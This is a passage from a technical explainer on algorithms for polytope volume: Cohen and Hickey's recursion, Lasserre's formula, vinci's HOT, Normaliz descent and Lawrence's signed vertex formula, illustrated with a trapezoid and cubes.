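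Using pyramids for everything wastes time because the program has to compute each pyramid's hull from scratch. Normaliz therefore starts with the plain method and switches to pyramids when the lists get too long. On one example with about 103 million simplices, the plain method needed 21 GB of memory and almost five hours on 20 threads just to build the triangulation. The combined method took 44 seconds. With it, Normaliz has handled triangulations of about $5 \cdot 10^{11}$ simplices in dimension 24.

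### Lifting the vertices to a paraboloid

A program that computes only convex hulls can also triangulate a polytope's interior by working in one more dimension. It gives each vertex $x$ the extra coordinate $|x|^2$, which places the vertex on a paraboloid, and computes the convex hull of the lifted points. Dropping the extra coordinate from the facets on the underside of this hull gives the Delaunay triangulation. A vertical line through a point of the polytope enters the lifted hull at exactly one height, so the projected facets cover the polytope without overlapping.

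Lifting does not triangulate the trapezoid. The lifted points $(3/4,1/4,5/8)$, $(3/4,3/4,9/8)$, $(1,1,2)$ and $(1,0,1)$ all lie on the plane $z = \tfrac52 x + y - \tfrac32$, so the underside is a single quadrilateral that projects to the whole trapezoid. This happens because the four vertices lie on a circle, with centre $(5/4,1/2)$. Cubes have the same problem in every dimension, since all $2^d$ vertices lie on one sphere.

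To fix this, we can raise one of the lifted points slightly. If we raise the one above $(3/4,3/4)$, the underside folds along the diagonal between its two neighbours, and we get the triangles of area $1/8$ and $1/16$ again. Heights other than the paraboloid's also work, provided that every facet on the underside is a simplex. SageMath's manual page *Base class for polyhedra* calls triangulations that arise this way, as "shadows" of a polyhedron in one higher dimension, *regular*.

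The method needs only the vertices as input, which is convenient if we don't have the facets. But a hull in dimension $d+1$ can be very large, and the facets on its upper side are of no use. When Enge repeated the old volume computations in 2020, Qhull needed about 3 GB of memory for the 10-dimensional cube and ran out of memory for the 14-dimensional one.

### Cohen and Hickey's recursion

Cohen and Hickey (1979), in *Two Algorithms for Determining Volumes of Convex Polyhedra*, gave a method that uses no extra points and no extra dimension. Pick a vertex $v$ of the polytope $P$. Every facet $F$ that does not contain $v$ is the base of a pyramid with apex $v$, and these pyramids fill $P$. Triangulate each of these facets in the same way, and join the resulting simplices to $v$:

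$$T(P) = \{\,\mathrm{conv}(v, S) \ :\ S \in T(F),\ F \text{ a facet of } P,\ v \notin F\,\}.$$

The facets that contain $v$ would only give flat pyramids, so we can ignore them. The recursion ends at edges, which are already simplices.

A program can represent each face by the set of its vertices' indices. To find the facets of a face, it intersects this set with the vertex sets of the polytope's other facets and keeps the maximal intersections. This requires both the vertices and the facets, but the program uses no coordinates until it computes the determinants at the end, so rounding errors can't affect how it divides the polytope.

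The program may choose any vertex in each face. Two neighbouring pyramids can then divide their common face differently, so that some of the simplices don't meet along whole faces. Glazyrin and many others would call the result a *dissection*, not a triangulation. This doesn't affect the volume, since the interiors of the simplices still don't overlap.

We now run the recursion on the three-dimensional unit cube. We write 110 for the vertex $(1,1,0)$, and so on, and start with $v = 000$. The three facets that don't contain $v$ are the squares $x=1$, $y=1$ and $z=1$. In each square we pick the vertex closest to 000, which leaves the two edges that don't contain that vertex.

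| Square | Vertex picked | Opposite edges | Tetrahedra |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 100 | 110–111, 101–111 | 000, 100, 110, 111 and 000, 100, 101, 111 |
| $y=1$ | 010 | 110–111, 011–111 | 000, 010, 110, 111 and 000, 010, 011, 111 |
| $z=1$ | 001 | 101–111, 011–111 | 000, 001, 101, 111 and 000, 001, 011, 111 |

The recursion has produced $3 \cdot 2 = 3! = 6$ tetrahedra. The vertices of each one form a path from 000 to 111 that changes one coordinate at a time, with one path for each order of the coordinates. These are the simplices from the derivation of the $d!$ in the volume formula, so each has volume $1/6$. *The Computational Complexity of the Housing Market* (2024), which uses them for a problem in economics, calls this division Kuhn's triangulation.

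### Why cubes need so many simplices

A vertex of the $d$-dimensional cube lies on $d$ of the $2d$ facets. The other $d$ facets are cubes of dimension $d-1$, so the number of simplices satisfies $N(d) = d \cdot N(d-1)$, which gives $N(d) = d!$ whichever vertices we choose. This is 3,628,800 for $d=10$ and about 87 billion for $d=14$. In 2020, Enge still listed the 14-dimensional cube as intractable for this method. Boundary triangulation produces twice as many simplices, because using the recursion on each of the $2d$ facets gives $2d \cdot (d-1)! = 2 \cdot d!$. Much of the work is repeated, because the recursion reaches the same small faces along many different routes. Storing the volumes of these faces avoids the repetition, as the next section explains.

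A verifier's input region is often a box, and a linear region that fills most of the box can have a similar face structure. Triangulating that linear region can therefore take a similar number of simplices to triangulating a cube, even though the cube's own volume can be found without triangulation.

A triangulation of the unit $d$-cube that uses only the cube's vertices can have at most $d!$ simplices. The edge determinant of each simplex is a nonzero integer, so its volume is at least $1/d!$. *Lower bounds for simplicial covers and triangulations of cubes* notes that $d!$ is also the smallest possible number only when $d=2$. In three dimensions, cutting off the four corners 000, 110, 101 and 011, each with volume $1/6$, leaves a tetrahedron of volume $1/3$, for a total of five simplices.

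How much we can hope to save in general depends on how large a single simplex can be. If we write $d+1$ vertices of the unit cube as rows and put a 1 in front of each, we get a square matrix $M$. Up to sign, its determinant equals that of the edge vectors of the simplex the vertices span, so the simplex has volume $|\det M|/d!$.

Now subtract half of the first column from each of the other columns. This doesn't change the determinant, but it turns every 0 in those columns into $-1/2$ and every 1 into $1/2$. The first column has length $\sqrt{d+1}$, and each of the other $d$ columns now has length $\sqrt{d+1}/2$. By Hadamard's inequality, a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of its columns. (A slanted box with given edge lengths has the largest volume when the edges are perpendicular.) Therefore

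$$|\det M| \ \le\ \sqrt{d+1}\left(\frac{\sqrt{d+1}}{2}\right)^{d} = \frac{(d+1)^{(d+1)/2}}{2^d}.$$

The simplices have a total volume of 1, and none is larger than this bound divided by $d!$, so their number $N$ satisfies

$$N \ \ge\ \frac{2^d\, d!}{(d+1)^{(d+1)/2}}.$$

For $d=10$ the bound is about 6,960, or 0.2% of the recursion's 3,628,800, but the bound still grows faster than any exponential function of $d$. The number of simplices in any triangulation that uses only the cube's vertices must grow at least this fast.

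The true minimum is also well above Hadamard's bound. Glazyrin proves that at least $(d+1)^{(d-1)/2}$ simplices are necessary, which is about 48,560 for $d=10$. Glazyrin counts how many vertices of each simplex lie on the facet $x_1 = 0$. In any triangulation, the simplices with exactly $i$ vertices there have a total volume of $1/d$, for every $i$ from 1 to $d$. In the table of six tetrahedra, for example, two have one vertex on $x=0$, two have two and two have three, so each group has volume $1/3$. The same rule holds for every other coordinate. A simplex can reach Hadamard's maximum only if its vertices are evenly divided between opposite facets, and the rule limits the total volume of such simplices. The rest are smaller, so the triangulation needs more simplices.

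The table compares these numbers, with both lower bounds rounded up. The minima are the ones Glazyrin lists for triangulations whose simplices meet along whole faces.

| $d$ | Recursion, $d!$ | Smallest triangulation | Hadamard bound | Glazyrin's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 7 | 12 |
| 5 | 120 | 67 | 18 | 36 |
| 6 | 720 | 308 | 51 | 130 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 1,493 | 158 | 512 |

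Looking for a smaller triangulation before computing a volume is rarely worthwhile. According to *Asymptotically efficient triangulations of the d-cube*, finding the minima for dimensions 6 and 7 involved a problem with 1,456,318 variables, even after using the cube's symmetries. The best general construction that Glazyrin cites needs on the order of $0.816^d \cdot d!$ simplices. This saves an exponentially growing factor, but $d!$ grows much faster. Hadamard's bound also holds for triangulations with extra points inside the cube, because some simplex of the largest possible volume has all its vertices at the cube's corners. Glazyrin's bound does not cover such triangulations, and Glazyrin calls it a famous open problem whether extra points could substantially reduce the number of simplices.

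### Cross-polytopes and the early stop

A high dimension does not always rule out triangulation. Erickson and Jones (2026), in *A lattice path model for the volume of the Monge polytope*, study a family of polytopes whose points are matrices from transport problems. They checked their volume formula by brute-force triangulation in SageMath, and their laptops managed this up to dimension 35. (The formula itself, which works only for this family, gave the volume in dimension 399 in a fraction of a second.)

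The cross-polytope shows most clearly how much the number of simplices can depend on the polytope. Its vertices are the points at distance 1 from the origin in both directions along each axis. Let $v = (1,0,\dots,0)$. Half of the $2^d$ facets contain $v$, and the other half contain the opposite vertex. Every facet is already a simplex, so Cohen and Hickey's method gives one simplex for each facet that does not contain $v$, or $2^{d-1}$ in all. Each has determinant $\pm 2$, so the total volume is $2^d/d!$. With $d=3$ this is four tetrahedra of volume $1/3$, which agrees with the octahedron's volume of $4/3$. In dimension 14 there are 8,192 simplices, compared with 87 billion for the cube. In Enge's runs in dimension 9, the method took about 0.001 seconds on the cross-polytope and 1.2 seconds on the cube.

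A program gets the full benefit only if it recognises simplices early. Without a check for them, the recursion continues from each facet down to the edges. At every level the program intersects the current face with the other facets, of which there are 16,384 in dimension 14, only to reproduce the simplex it started with. The check only needs to count vertices, because a $k$-dimensional face is a simplex exactly when it has $k+1$ of them. In dimension 14 the check saves about 1.6 billion intersections, because the recursion would otherwise go down 12 levels from each of the 8,192 facets opposite $v$.

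Normaliz has a similar shortcut. If a visible facet has only $d$ vertices, joining it to the new vertex gives exactly one simplex, so the program doesn't search its list of earlier simplices. Neither shortcut helps much with cubes, where every face of dimension 2 or more is a square or a cube.

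## Recursing over faces: Lasserre's method and its descendants

The 10-dimensional cube has 59,049 faces, far fewer than the 3,628,800 simplices that Cohen and Hickey's recursion produces. To compute the volume of each face only once, we need a formula that gives a polytope's volume in terms of the volumes of its facets.

### Lasserre's formula

Lasserre (1983), in *An analytical expression and an algorithm for the volume*, gave such a formula for a polytope $P$ in H-representation:

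$$\mathrm{vol}(P) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{b_i}{\lVert a_i \rVert}\, \mathrm{vol}(F_i).$$

Here $F_i$ is the set of points of $P$ where $a_i \cdot x = b_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(F_i)$ is its $(d-1)$-dimensional volume. The formula can be used without knowing the vertices of $P$.

Each term is the volume of a pyramid with its apex at the origin. A pyramid's volume is its height times the volume of its base, divided by $d$. The height is $b_i/\lVert a_i \rVert$, the distance from the origin to the hyperplane, with a minus sign if the origin violates the inequality. If the origin is inside $P$, no term is negative and the pyramids fill $P$. If it is outside, a ray from the origin can enter $P$ through a facet with negative $b_i$ and leave through one with positive $b_i$. The pyramid over the exit facet covers the ray from the origin to the exit point, and the pyramid over the entry facet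 removes the part before $P$.

The origin is outside the trapezoid, so some of its terms are negative:

| Inequality | $b_i/\lVert a_i \rVert$ | Length of side | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-x \le -3/4$ | $-3/4$ | $1/2$ | $-3/8$ |
| $x \le 1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| $-x-y \le -1$ | $-1/\sqrt2$ | $\sqrt2/4$ | $-1/4$ |
| $-x+y \le 0$ | $0$ | $\sqrt2/4$ | $0$ |

Each product is twice the signed area of a triangle we found by going round the polygon with the origin as apex. The products sum to $3/8$, so the polygon's area is half of that, $3/16$.

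The formula also follows from Euler's identity for homogeneous functions, which is how Lasserre, in *Volume and Integration*, explains it. Keep $A$ fixed and let $V(b)$ be the volume as a function of the right-hand sides. Multiplying every $b_i$ by $t > 0$ enlarges the polytope by a factor of $t$ in every direction, so $V(tb) = t^d\, V(b)$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

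$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\, \frac{\partial V}{\partial b_i} = d\, V(b).$$

Increasing $b_i$ by a small $\varepsilon$ moves the hyperplane outwards by $\varepsilon/\lVert a_i \rVert$. This adds a thin layer of volume about $\varepsilon\, \mathrm{vol}(F_i)/\lVert a_i \rVert$ over the facet. The derivative is therefore $\mathrm{vol}(F_i)/\lVert a_i \rVert$, and dividing by $d$ gives Lasserre's formula.

Xu (2008), in *Multivariate Splines and Polytopes*, gives another proof of the formula, using spline functions and assuming that $V$ is differentiable at $b$. Duplicate inequalities violate this assumption. If the trapezoid's list contains both $x \le 1$ and $2x \le 2$, relaxing one of them leaves the area unchanged, while tightening it reduces the area. The formula then counts the side $x=1$ twice and gives an area of $11/16$. A redundant inequality that touches the polytope only at a corner, such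 as $y \le 1$, does not affect the computed area here because its $F_i$ has length zero.

In *Integration on a convex polytope*, Lasserre extends the same argument to integrals of homogeneous functions. If $f$ has degree $q$, we replace $1/d$ with $1/(d+q)$ and the volume of each facet with the integral of $f$ over it. For $f = x$ on the trapezoid, the integral is $1/6$, and dividing by the area gives an average $x$ of $8/9$. The network's output there is $2x-1$, so its average output is $7/9$. A verifier can therefore measure how badly the network violates the limit of $1/2$ in this region, as well as how often.

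### Eliminating a variable

To turn the formula into an algorithm, we need the volume of each facet, which is a $(d-1)$-dimensional polytope at a slant in $d$-dimensional space. We solve $a_i \cdot x = b_i$ for one variable $x_j$ and substitute the result into the other inequalities. This projects the facet onto the remaining coordinates and multiplies its volume by $|a_{ij}|/\lVert a_i \rVert$. If $P_i$ is the projected facet, the formula becomes

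$$\mathrm{vol}(P) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{b_i}{|a_{ij}|}\, \mathrm{vol}(P_i).$$

The lengths $\lVert a_i \rVert$ have cancelled, so the formula has no square roots and a program can use exact fractions throughout. The program applies the same formula to each $P_i$ and repeats this until only one variable is left and each polytope is an interval.

On the trapezoid's side $x+y=1$, for example, we substitute $x = 1-y$. The other three inequalities become $y \ge 0$, $y \le 1/4$ and $y \le 1/2$, which define an interval of length $1/4$. Since $b_i/|a_{ij}| = -1$, this side contributes $-1/4$, as in the table.

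The coefficient $a_{ij}$ is the pivot. In floating-point arithmetic, dividing by a very small pivot magnifies rounding errors, so by default vinci looks for the largest pivot in absolute value. According to Enge, the published timings of Lasserre's method were measured with a faster rule that accepts the first pivot above 0.01.

After each substitution, the program must find parallel inequalities that bound the same side, such as $y \le 1/4$ and $y \le 1/2$, and keep only the tightest. It must also delete exact duplicates. Suppose we add the redundant inequality $x+y \le 2$ to the unit cube in three dimensions. It touches the cube only along an edge, so it contributes nothing at the top level. But on the facet $x=1$ it becomes $y \le 1$, which is already in the list. If the program keeps both copies, it computes the area of this facet as $3/2$. The same happens on the facet $y=1$, and the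 cube's volume comes out as $4/3$.

Removing redundant inequalities at the start doesn't always prevent duplicates later in the recursion. In dimension 4 and above, they can appear if more than $d$ facets meet at a vertex, even when the original list has none. In a simple polytope, two different hyperplanes never cut the same facet out of a face, so exact duplicates can't arise this way. Most linear regions of trained networks should be simple.

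### Moving the origin to a corner

Translating a polytope doesn't change its volume, so we can put the origin anywhere. Moving it to a point $v$ replaces $b$ with $b - Av$. If $v$ is a vertex, at least $d$ of the new right-hand sides are zero, and the program can skip those facets.

With the origin at the trapezoid's corner $(1,1)$, the sides $x=1$ and $y=x$ drop out. The side $x = 3/4$ contributes $1/4 \cdot 1/2 = 1/8$, and the side $x+y=1$ contributes $1/4$. The sum is again $3/8$. There is nothing to subtract, because a vertex satisfies all the inequalities. (A point outside the polytope where $d$ hyperplanes meet would also make $d$ terms vanish, but some of the others could then be negative.)

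Xu works out a polygon that already has a corner at the origin. It consists of the points with non-negative coordinates that satisfy

$$y_1 + y_2 \le z, \qquad -2y_1 + 2y_2 \le z, \qquad 2y_1 - y_2 \le z.$$

The two of its five sides that lie on the axes contribute nothing. The other three contribute $\tfrac{5}{12} z^2$, $\tfrac18 z^2$ and $\tfrac16 z^2$, and half their sum is the area, $\tfrac{17}{48} z^2$. Xu's spline formula gives the same result.

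### Storing face volumes

Shifting the origin reduces the number of branches at each level, but the recursion still reaches the same faces repeatedly. On the three-dimensional cube, it reaches the edge where $x=1$ and $y=1$ once through the facet $x=1$ and once through the facet $y=1$. The revised form of Lasserre's method stores each face's volume, labelled with the set of inequalities that hold with equality on that face, and looks it up when the recursion returns there.

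The recursion computes the volume of a face's projection rather than of the face itself, so the result depends on which variables are eliminated. For example, the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$ has projected length 1 if we eliminate $x$ and 2 if we eliminate $y$. If two routes to the same face eliminate different variables, the program must convert the stored volume before using it. Let $A_S$ contain the rows of $A$ that hold with equality on the face. The projected volume is proportional to the absolute value of the determinant of the columns of $A_S$ that belong to the eliminated variables, so multiplying by the ratio of two such values converts one projected volume into the other.

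For small faces, recomputing the volume can be faster than looking it up and converting it. With the default settings in *lass.ads*, part of an Ada implementation, the program uses stored volumes only in dimension 4 and above and shifts the origin only in dimension 5 and above.

For a cube, storage reduces the work from order $d!$ to order $d^4\,3^d$. The factor $3^d$ is the number of faces, since each coordinate on a face is fixed at one end, fixed at the other, or free. The polynomial factor covers the eliminations and look-ups. The table counts the recursion's visits to faces of the 10-dimensional cube, down to the edges, with and without each improvement. The cube is centred at the origin, so none of the terms vanish until we shift it.

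| Version | Visits in dimension 10 |
|---|---|
| neither | about 1.9 billion edges, with repeats |
| shifting only | 3,628,800 edges, with repeats |
| storing only | 58,025 different faces |
| both | 1,023 different faces |

The improvements work better together. With the origin at one corner of the cube, the recursion reaches only faces that contain the opposite corner. There are $2^{10} - 1$ of these, excluding the corner itself.

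Storing volumes uses memory, because the program has to keep them until it no longer needs them. According to ManKier's *vinci* manual page, the option `-s` sets the number of recursion levels for which vinci stores results. A higher number can make the computation much faster but uses more memory.

Lasserre's method also slows down badly when there are many inequalities. Without a list of vertices, it has to carry nearly all the inequalities into each facet to find out which ones matter there. In the old timings that Enge reprints, it took 2,700 seconds on the 9-dimensional cross-polytope, which has 512 facets. Cohen and Hickey's method, which uses the vertices as well as the inequalities, took 0.3 seconds.

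### HOT: stored volumes with known vertices

HOT, short for "hybrid orthonormalisation technique", is vinci's default method. It uses both descriptions of the polytope and combines Cohen and Hickey's pyramids with stored face volumes. Cohen and Hickey's method carries the apexes down to the bottom of the recursion and computes a determinant there, so it has no face volumes to store. HOT instead computes the volume of each pyramid as the volume of the facet times the height of the apex $v$ above it, divided by the dimension.

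The height is measured within the current face, perpendicular to the facet. To compute it, we use an orthonormal basis for the facet, which is a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions inside it. We take the vector from any point of the facet to $v$ and subtract its components along the basis vectors. The remainder is perpendicular to the facet, and its length is the height. Dividing the remainder by its length gives the one extra vector we need for a basis of the current face.

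In the trapezoid with $v = (1,1)$, the side from $(1,0)$ to $(3/4,1/4)$ has direction $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. The vector from $(1,0)$ to $v$ is $(0,1)$, and removing its component along the side leaves $(1/2,1/2)$. The length of this vector, $1/\sqrt2$, is the height of the larger triangle. The side has length $\sqrt2/4$, so the triangle's area is $\frac12 \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt2} \cdot \frac{\sqrt2}{4} = \frac18$.

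HOT's running time on a $d$-dimensional cube is of order $d^2\,4^d$. The cube has $2^d$ vertices and each lies on $2^d$ faces, so listing the vertices of every face produces $4^d$ entries. In the old timings, HOT took 18 seconds on the 10-dimensional cube, compared with 940 for Cohen and Hickey's method and 0.5 for Lasserre's. On the 9-dimensional cross-polytope it took 0.3 seconds, as fast as Cohen and Hickey's. HOT is slower than Lasserre's method on cubes but is practical for a much wider range of polytopes.

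HOT adds only non-negative terms, so large numbers never cancel. It is the vinci algorithm that correctly found the volume of $1.26 \cdot 10^{-25}$ for the polytope comparing four voting schemes. In *Polytope volume by descent in the face lattice*, Bruns and Ichim (2018) compared vinci's values with exact fractions and found them very good, but knew of no error bound that one could state in advance.

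### Lattice-normalised volume

HOT's heights and face volumes contain square roots, so they cannot be written as plain fractions. Normaliz avoids the roots by measuring faces in a different unit. The lattice is the set of points with whole-number coordinates. The lattice-normalised volume $\mathrm{Vol}$ assigns volume 1 to the smallest simplex with lattice points as vertices in the line, plane or higher-dimensional space spanned by a face. If that space contains no lattice points, we first shift it to pass through the origin. The diagonal of the unit square has ordinary length $\sqrt2$ but lattice length 1, because no lattice points lie between its ends. For a full-dimensional polytope, $\mathrm{Vol}$ is $d!$ times the ordinary volume.

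Heights need a matching unit. Write the hyperplane of a facet $F$ as $\lambda(x) = \beta$, where the coefficients of $\lambda$ are whole numbers with no common factor. The lattice height of a point $v$ is then $\mathrm{Ht}_F(v) = |\lambda(v) - \beta|$. With these units, the pyramid formula for a point $v$ of $P$ becomes

$$\mathrm{Vol}(P) = \sum_{F} \mathrm{Ht}_F(v)\, \mathrm{Vol}(F),$$

where the sum is over all facets. There are no square roots, and the factor $1/d$ has gone too.

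For the trapezoid and $v = (1,1)$, the side on $x+y=1$ has lattice height $|1+1-1| = 1$. This side runs from $(1,0)$ to $(3/4,1/4)$, a quarter of the lattice step $(-1,1)$, so its lattice length is $1/4$. The side on $x=3/4$ has lattice height $1/4$ and lattice length $1/2$. This gives $\mathrm{Vol} = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8$, and dividing by $2!$ gives $3/16$. These are the terms of Lasserre's formula with the origin at $(1,1)$. In general, the factor $\lVert a_i \rVert$ in Lasserre's formula cancels the ratio between ordinary and lattice volume on the facet, and Xu's proof uses this cancellation.

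### Descent in the face lattice

Normaliz's descent algorithm applies the lattice formula from the top down. (The "face lattice" in its name is the system of all faces ordered by inclusion and has nothing to do with whole-number points.) HOT has to return to a face once it knows the volumes below it. Normaliz passes a weight forward instead:

1. Give the whole polytope weight 1 and set the total to 0.
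2. If a face $F$ is a simplex, multiply its volume by its weight and add the result to the total.
3. Otherwise choose a vertex $v$ of $F$. For each facet $G$ of $F$ that does not contain $v$, add $\mathrm{Ht}_G(v)$ times the weight of $F$ to the weight of $G$.
4. When all faces of one dimension are finished, delete them and go on to the next dimension.

Each face appears once, however many routes lead to it, and memory needs to hold only two consecutive dimensions.

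On the unit cube with $v = 000$, the squares $x=1$, $y=1$ and $z=1$ each get weight 1. In each square we again choose the vertex closest to 000, so the remaining edges are the three that end at 111. Each belongs to two of the squares and gets weight 2. Their lattice lengths are 1, so the total is $3 \cdot 2 = 6$, and dividing by $3!$ gives a volume of 1. Each edge implicitly represents two of the six tetrahedra in the triangulation.

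The choice of vertex affects how many faces the algorithm processes. Normaliz chooses the vertex with the fewest opposite facets and breaks ties in favour of one that lies on few of the other faces at the same level. This tie-break makes neighbouring faces share more of their facets, and Bruns and Ichim report that it typically reduces the number of faces by 20%.

Weights can replace a huge number of simplices. The implicit decomposition of one 55-dimensional polytope, connected with tables of scores, has $4.2 \cdot 10^{40}$ simplices, but Normaliz computed the volume from 6.7 million faces and 343 determinants in about four and a half hours on 20 threads. Descent does less well when there are far more facets than vertices. For a 35-dimensional polytope with 60 vertices and 29,387 facets, descent took 26 minutes, while Normaliz's ordinary triangulation took 30 seconds.

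### Time against memory

Bruns and Ichim ran all three recursive methods on one thread with a 500 GB memory limit. The first three polytopes in the table come from voting theory and have dimension 23.

| Polytope | Revised Lasserre | HOT | Normaliz descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict Borda | 85 s, 58 GB | 78 s, 1.4 GB | 4.6 min, 0.3 GB |
| Condorcet | out of memory | 50 min, 43 GB | 4.3 h, 4.3 GB |
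| 4 rules | out of memory | 7.9 h, 317 GB | 86 h, 35 GB |
| 20-dimensional cube | 33 s, 27 GB | out of memory | 43 min, 1.1 GB |

(Normaliz's times include finding the vertices, and vinci's do not. This makes little difference here, since Normaliz needed only seconds for that step.)

Lasserre's method is extremely fast on the cube but needs the most memory on the voting polytopes. HOT is several times faster than descent on these, partly because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which is faster than exact arithmetic, but descent uses about a tenth of HOT's memory on the two largest. Normaliz saves memory by deleting finished levels and by storing only the list of facets that contain each face. For "4 rules", which has 36 facets and 233,644 vertices, this list is far shorter than a list of vertices. However, the program must recompute a face's vertices whenever it processes that face, which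 takes extra time.

### Using symmetric faces

A polytope with many symmetries has many faces that are copies of one another. The square faces of a cube, for example, are all equivalent, so one could stand for the rest. Bruns describes a later version of descent that keeps one representative of each class of equivalent faces. Normaliz finds the classes with nauty, a program for detecting symmetries in graphs.

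If the polytope has many facets, the first step can use the symmetries too. Normaliz takes a point that every symmetry fixes, instead of a vertex, and computes the volume of only one facet from each class. The six facets of the unit cube form a single class. The cube's centre has height $1/2$ above each facet, and each facet has lattice area 2, so $\mathrm{Vol} = 6 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 6$, as before.

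Detecting equivalent faces takes a lot of computation, so Normaliz does it only if the user asks. For a 15-dimensional polytope from combinatorial optimisation, detection reduced the time from 197 seconds to under 5. For the 20-dimensional cross-polytope, it increased the time from 9 seconds to 15, because every facet is already a simplex and there was little to save. Detection can also take much more memory than a triangulation. On one 42-dimensional polytope, the symmetric version took 7 minutes and 101 GB, compared with 45 minutes and 4.3 GB for ordinary triangulation. A linear region of a trained network rarely has symmetries, so for a verifier the check would usually just add time.

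## Summing over vertices: Lawrence's signed formula

The recursive methods process faces of every dimension, but Lawrence found a formula that needs only the vertices. A 10-dimensional cube, for example, has 59,049 faces, of which 1,024 are vertices. In the formula, each vertex contributes a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the polytope's volume.

### The formula

Let $P$ be a simple polytope $Ax \le b$ in which exactly $d$ of the inequalities are tight (hold with equality) at each vertex. Choose a vector $c$ and a number $q$. Then

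$$\mathrm{vol}(P) = \sum_{v} \frac{(c \cdot v + q)^d}{d!\ |\det A_v|\ \gamma_1 \gamma_2 \cdots \gamma_d}, \qquad \text{where } A_v^T \gamma = c.$$

The sum is over all vertices $v$, and the rows of $A_v$ are the normals $a_i$ of the $d$ tight inequalities. The $\gamma_i$ are the coefficients that express $c$ as a combination of these normals. They vary by vertex, while $c$ and $q$ are fixed. The determinant makes the result independent of how we scale the inequalities, since doubling an inequality doubles $|\det A_v|$ and halves its $\gamma_i$.

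Let $f(x) = c \cdot x + q$. Along the $i$-th of the $d$ edges at $v$, the $i$-th inequality gains slack while the others stay tight, and $f$ falls by $\gamma_i$ for every unit of slack. So $f$ falls as we leave $v$ if $\gamma_i$ is positive and rises if it is negative. If $f$ is constant along the edge, $\gamma_i$ is zero and the formula divides by zero.

For the trapezoid, this rules out $c = (1,0)$, because $c \cdot x$ is then constant along both vertical sides. It also rules out $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which each make $c \cdot x$ constant along a slanted side. Most vectors are allowed, because the forbidden ones lie in finitely many hyperplanes. Lawrence suggests using the powers of a sufficiently large number as the entries of $c$, but the choice affects rounding errors, as a later section explains.

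With $c = (2,1)$ and $q = 0$, the trapezoid gives the following terms. All four determinants have absolute value 1.

| Vertex | Tight inequalities | $\gamma_1, \gamma_2$ | $c \cdot v$ | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3/4, 1/4)$ | $-x \le -3/4$, $\ -x-y \le -1$ | $-1, -1$ | $7/4$ | $1.53125$ |
| $(3/4, 3/4)$ | $-x \le -3/4$, $\ -x+y \le 0$ | $-3, 1$ | $9/4$ | $-0.84375$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | $x \le 1$, $\ -x+y \le 0$ | $3, 1$ | $3$ | $1.5$ |
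| $(1, 0)$ | $x \le 1$, $\ -x-y \le -1$ | $1, -1$ | $2$ | $-2$ |

The sum is $0.1875 = 3/16$.

### The simplex behind each term

Apart from its sign, each term is the volume of the simplex enclosed by the $d$ hyperplanes at $v$ and the extra hyperplane $f(x) = 0$. In the example, the extra line is $2x + y = 0$, which passes below and to the left of the trapezoid. At $(1,1)$, the lines $x = 1$, $y = x$ and $2x + y = 0$ enclose a triangle with corners $(1,1)$, $(1,-2)$ and $(0,0)$. Its area is $3/2$, as in the table.

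The triangle for $(3/4,3/4)$ is the part of the triangle for $(1,1)$ to the left of $x = 3/4$. Subtracting it leaves a vertical strip between $x = 3/4$ and $x = 1$, which runs from the extra line up to $y = x$ and has area $21/32$. In the same way, the triangles for $(1,0)$ and $(3/4,1/4)$ differ by a strip that runs from the extra line up to $x + y = 1$ and has area $15/32$. Subtracting the second strip from the first leaves the trapezoid, with area $21/32 - 15/32 = 3/16$.

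Changing $q$ moves the extra hyperplane without turning it. With $q = -3$, the line is $2x + y = 3$, which passes through $(1,1)$, so the term for that vertex is zero. The other three terms become $25/32$, $-3/32$ and $-1/2$, and the sum is still $3/16$.

### The proof from Gram's relation

Lawrence's proof starts from Gram's relation, an old identity about tangent cones. The tangent cone at a face is the set of points that satisfy every inequality that is tight on that face. For a polygon, it is a wedge at each vertex, a half-plane at each side, and the whole plane for the polygon itself. Each tangent cone that contains a point $x$ contributes $+1$ if its face has even dimension and $-1$ if its face has odd dimension. By Gram's relation, these contributions add up to 1 if $x$ is in the polytope and 0 if it is not.

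A point inside the trapezoid is in all four wedges, all four half-planes and the plane, so its total is $4 - 4 + 1 = 1$. The point $(2, 1/2)$ is outside, beyond the side $x = 1$. It is in two wedges, three half-planes and the plane, so its total is $2 - 3 + 1 = 0$.

Haase explains why this works in *Polar decomposition and Brion's theorem*. The signed count of all the faces of a polytope is its Euler characteristic, which is 1. A point outside the polytope is missing from exactly the tangent cones of the faces visible from it. The visible faces also have a signed count of 1, so the tangent cones that do contain the point have a signed count of 1 − 1 = 0. Brianchon proved the three-dimensional case in 1837, and Gram proved it independently in 1874.

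Lawrence groups the faces by the vertex where $f$ is largest. Each face has exactly one such vertex, because $f$ is not constant along any edge. Since the polytope is simple, every subset $S$ of the $d$ inequalities at $v$ corresponds to a face of dimension $d - |S|$, on which the inequalities in $S$ are tight. This face belongs to the group of $v$ if $S$ contains the set $W$ of all inequalities with negative $\gamma_i$. Otherwise the face contains an edge along which $f$ rises from $v$.

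Take any point $x$, and let $T$ be the set of inequalities at $v$ that it satisfies. The tangent cone for $S$ contains $x$ exactly when $S$ is a subset of $T$. The group of $v$ therefore adds

$$\sum_{W \subseteq S \subseteq T} (-1)^{d - |S|}$$

to the count at $x$. If $T$ contains $W$ and at least one more inequality, we can pair the sets $S$ that include this inequality with those that don't, and everything cancels. If $T$ does not contain $W$, there is nothing to sum. The only points left are those with $T = W$, which satisfy the inequalities with negative $\gamma_i$ and violate those with positive $\gamma_i$. They form what Lawrence calls the *forward cone* at $v$. Its sign is $(-1)^{e(v)}$, where $e(v)$ is the number of positive $\gamma_i$.

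At $(1,0)$, for example, the group consists of the vertex and the side on $x+y=1$. The vertex's tangent cone is $x \le 1$, $x+y \ge 1$, and the side's is the half-plane $x+y \ge 1$. Subtracting the half-plane from the wedge leaves the region $x > 1$, $x+y \ge 1$ with a minus sign. Write $[\ldots]$ for the function that equals 1 where the conditions hold and 0 elsewhere. The trapezoid is then

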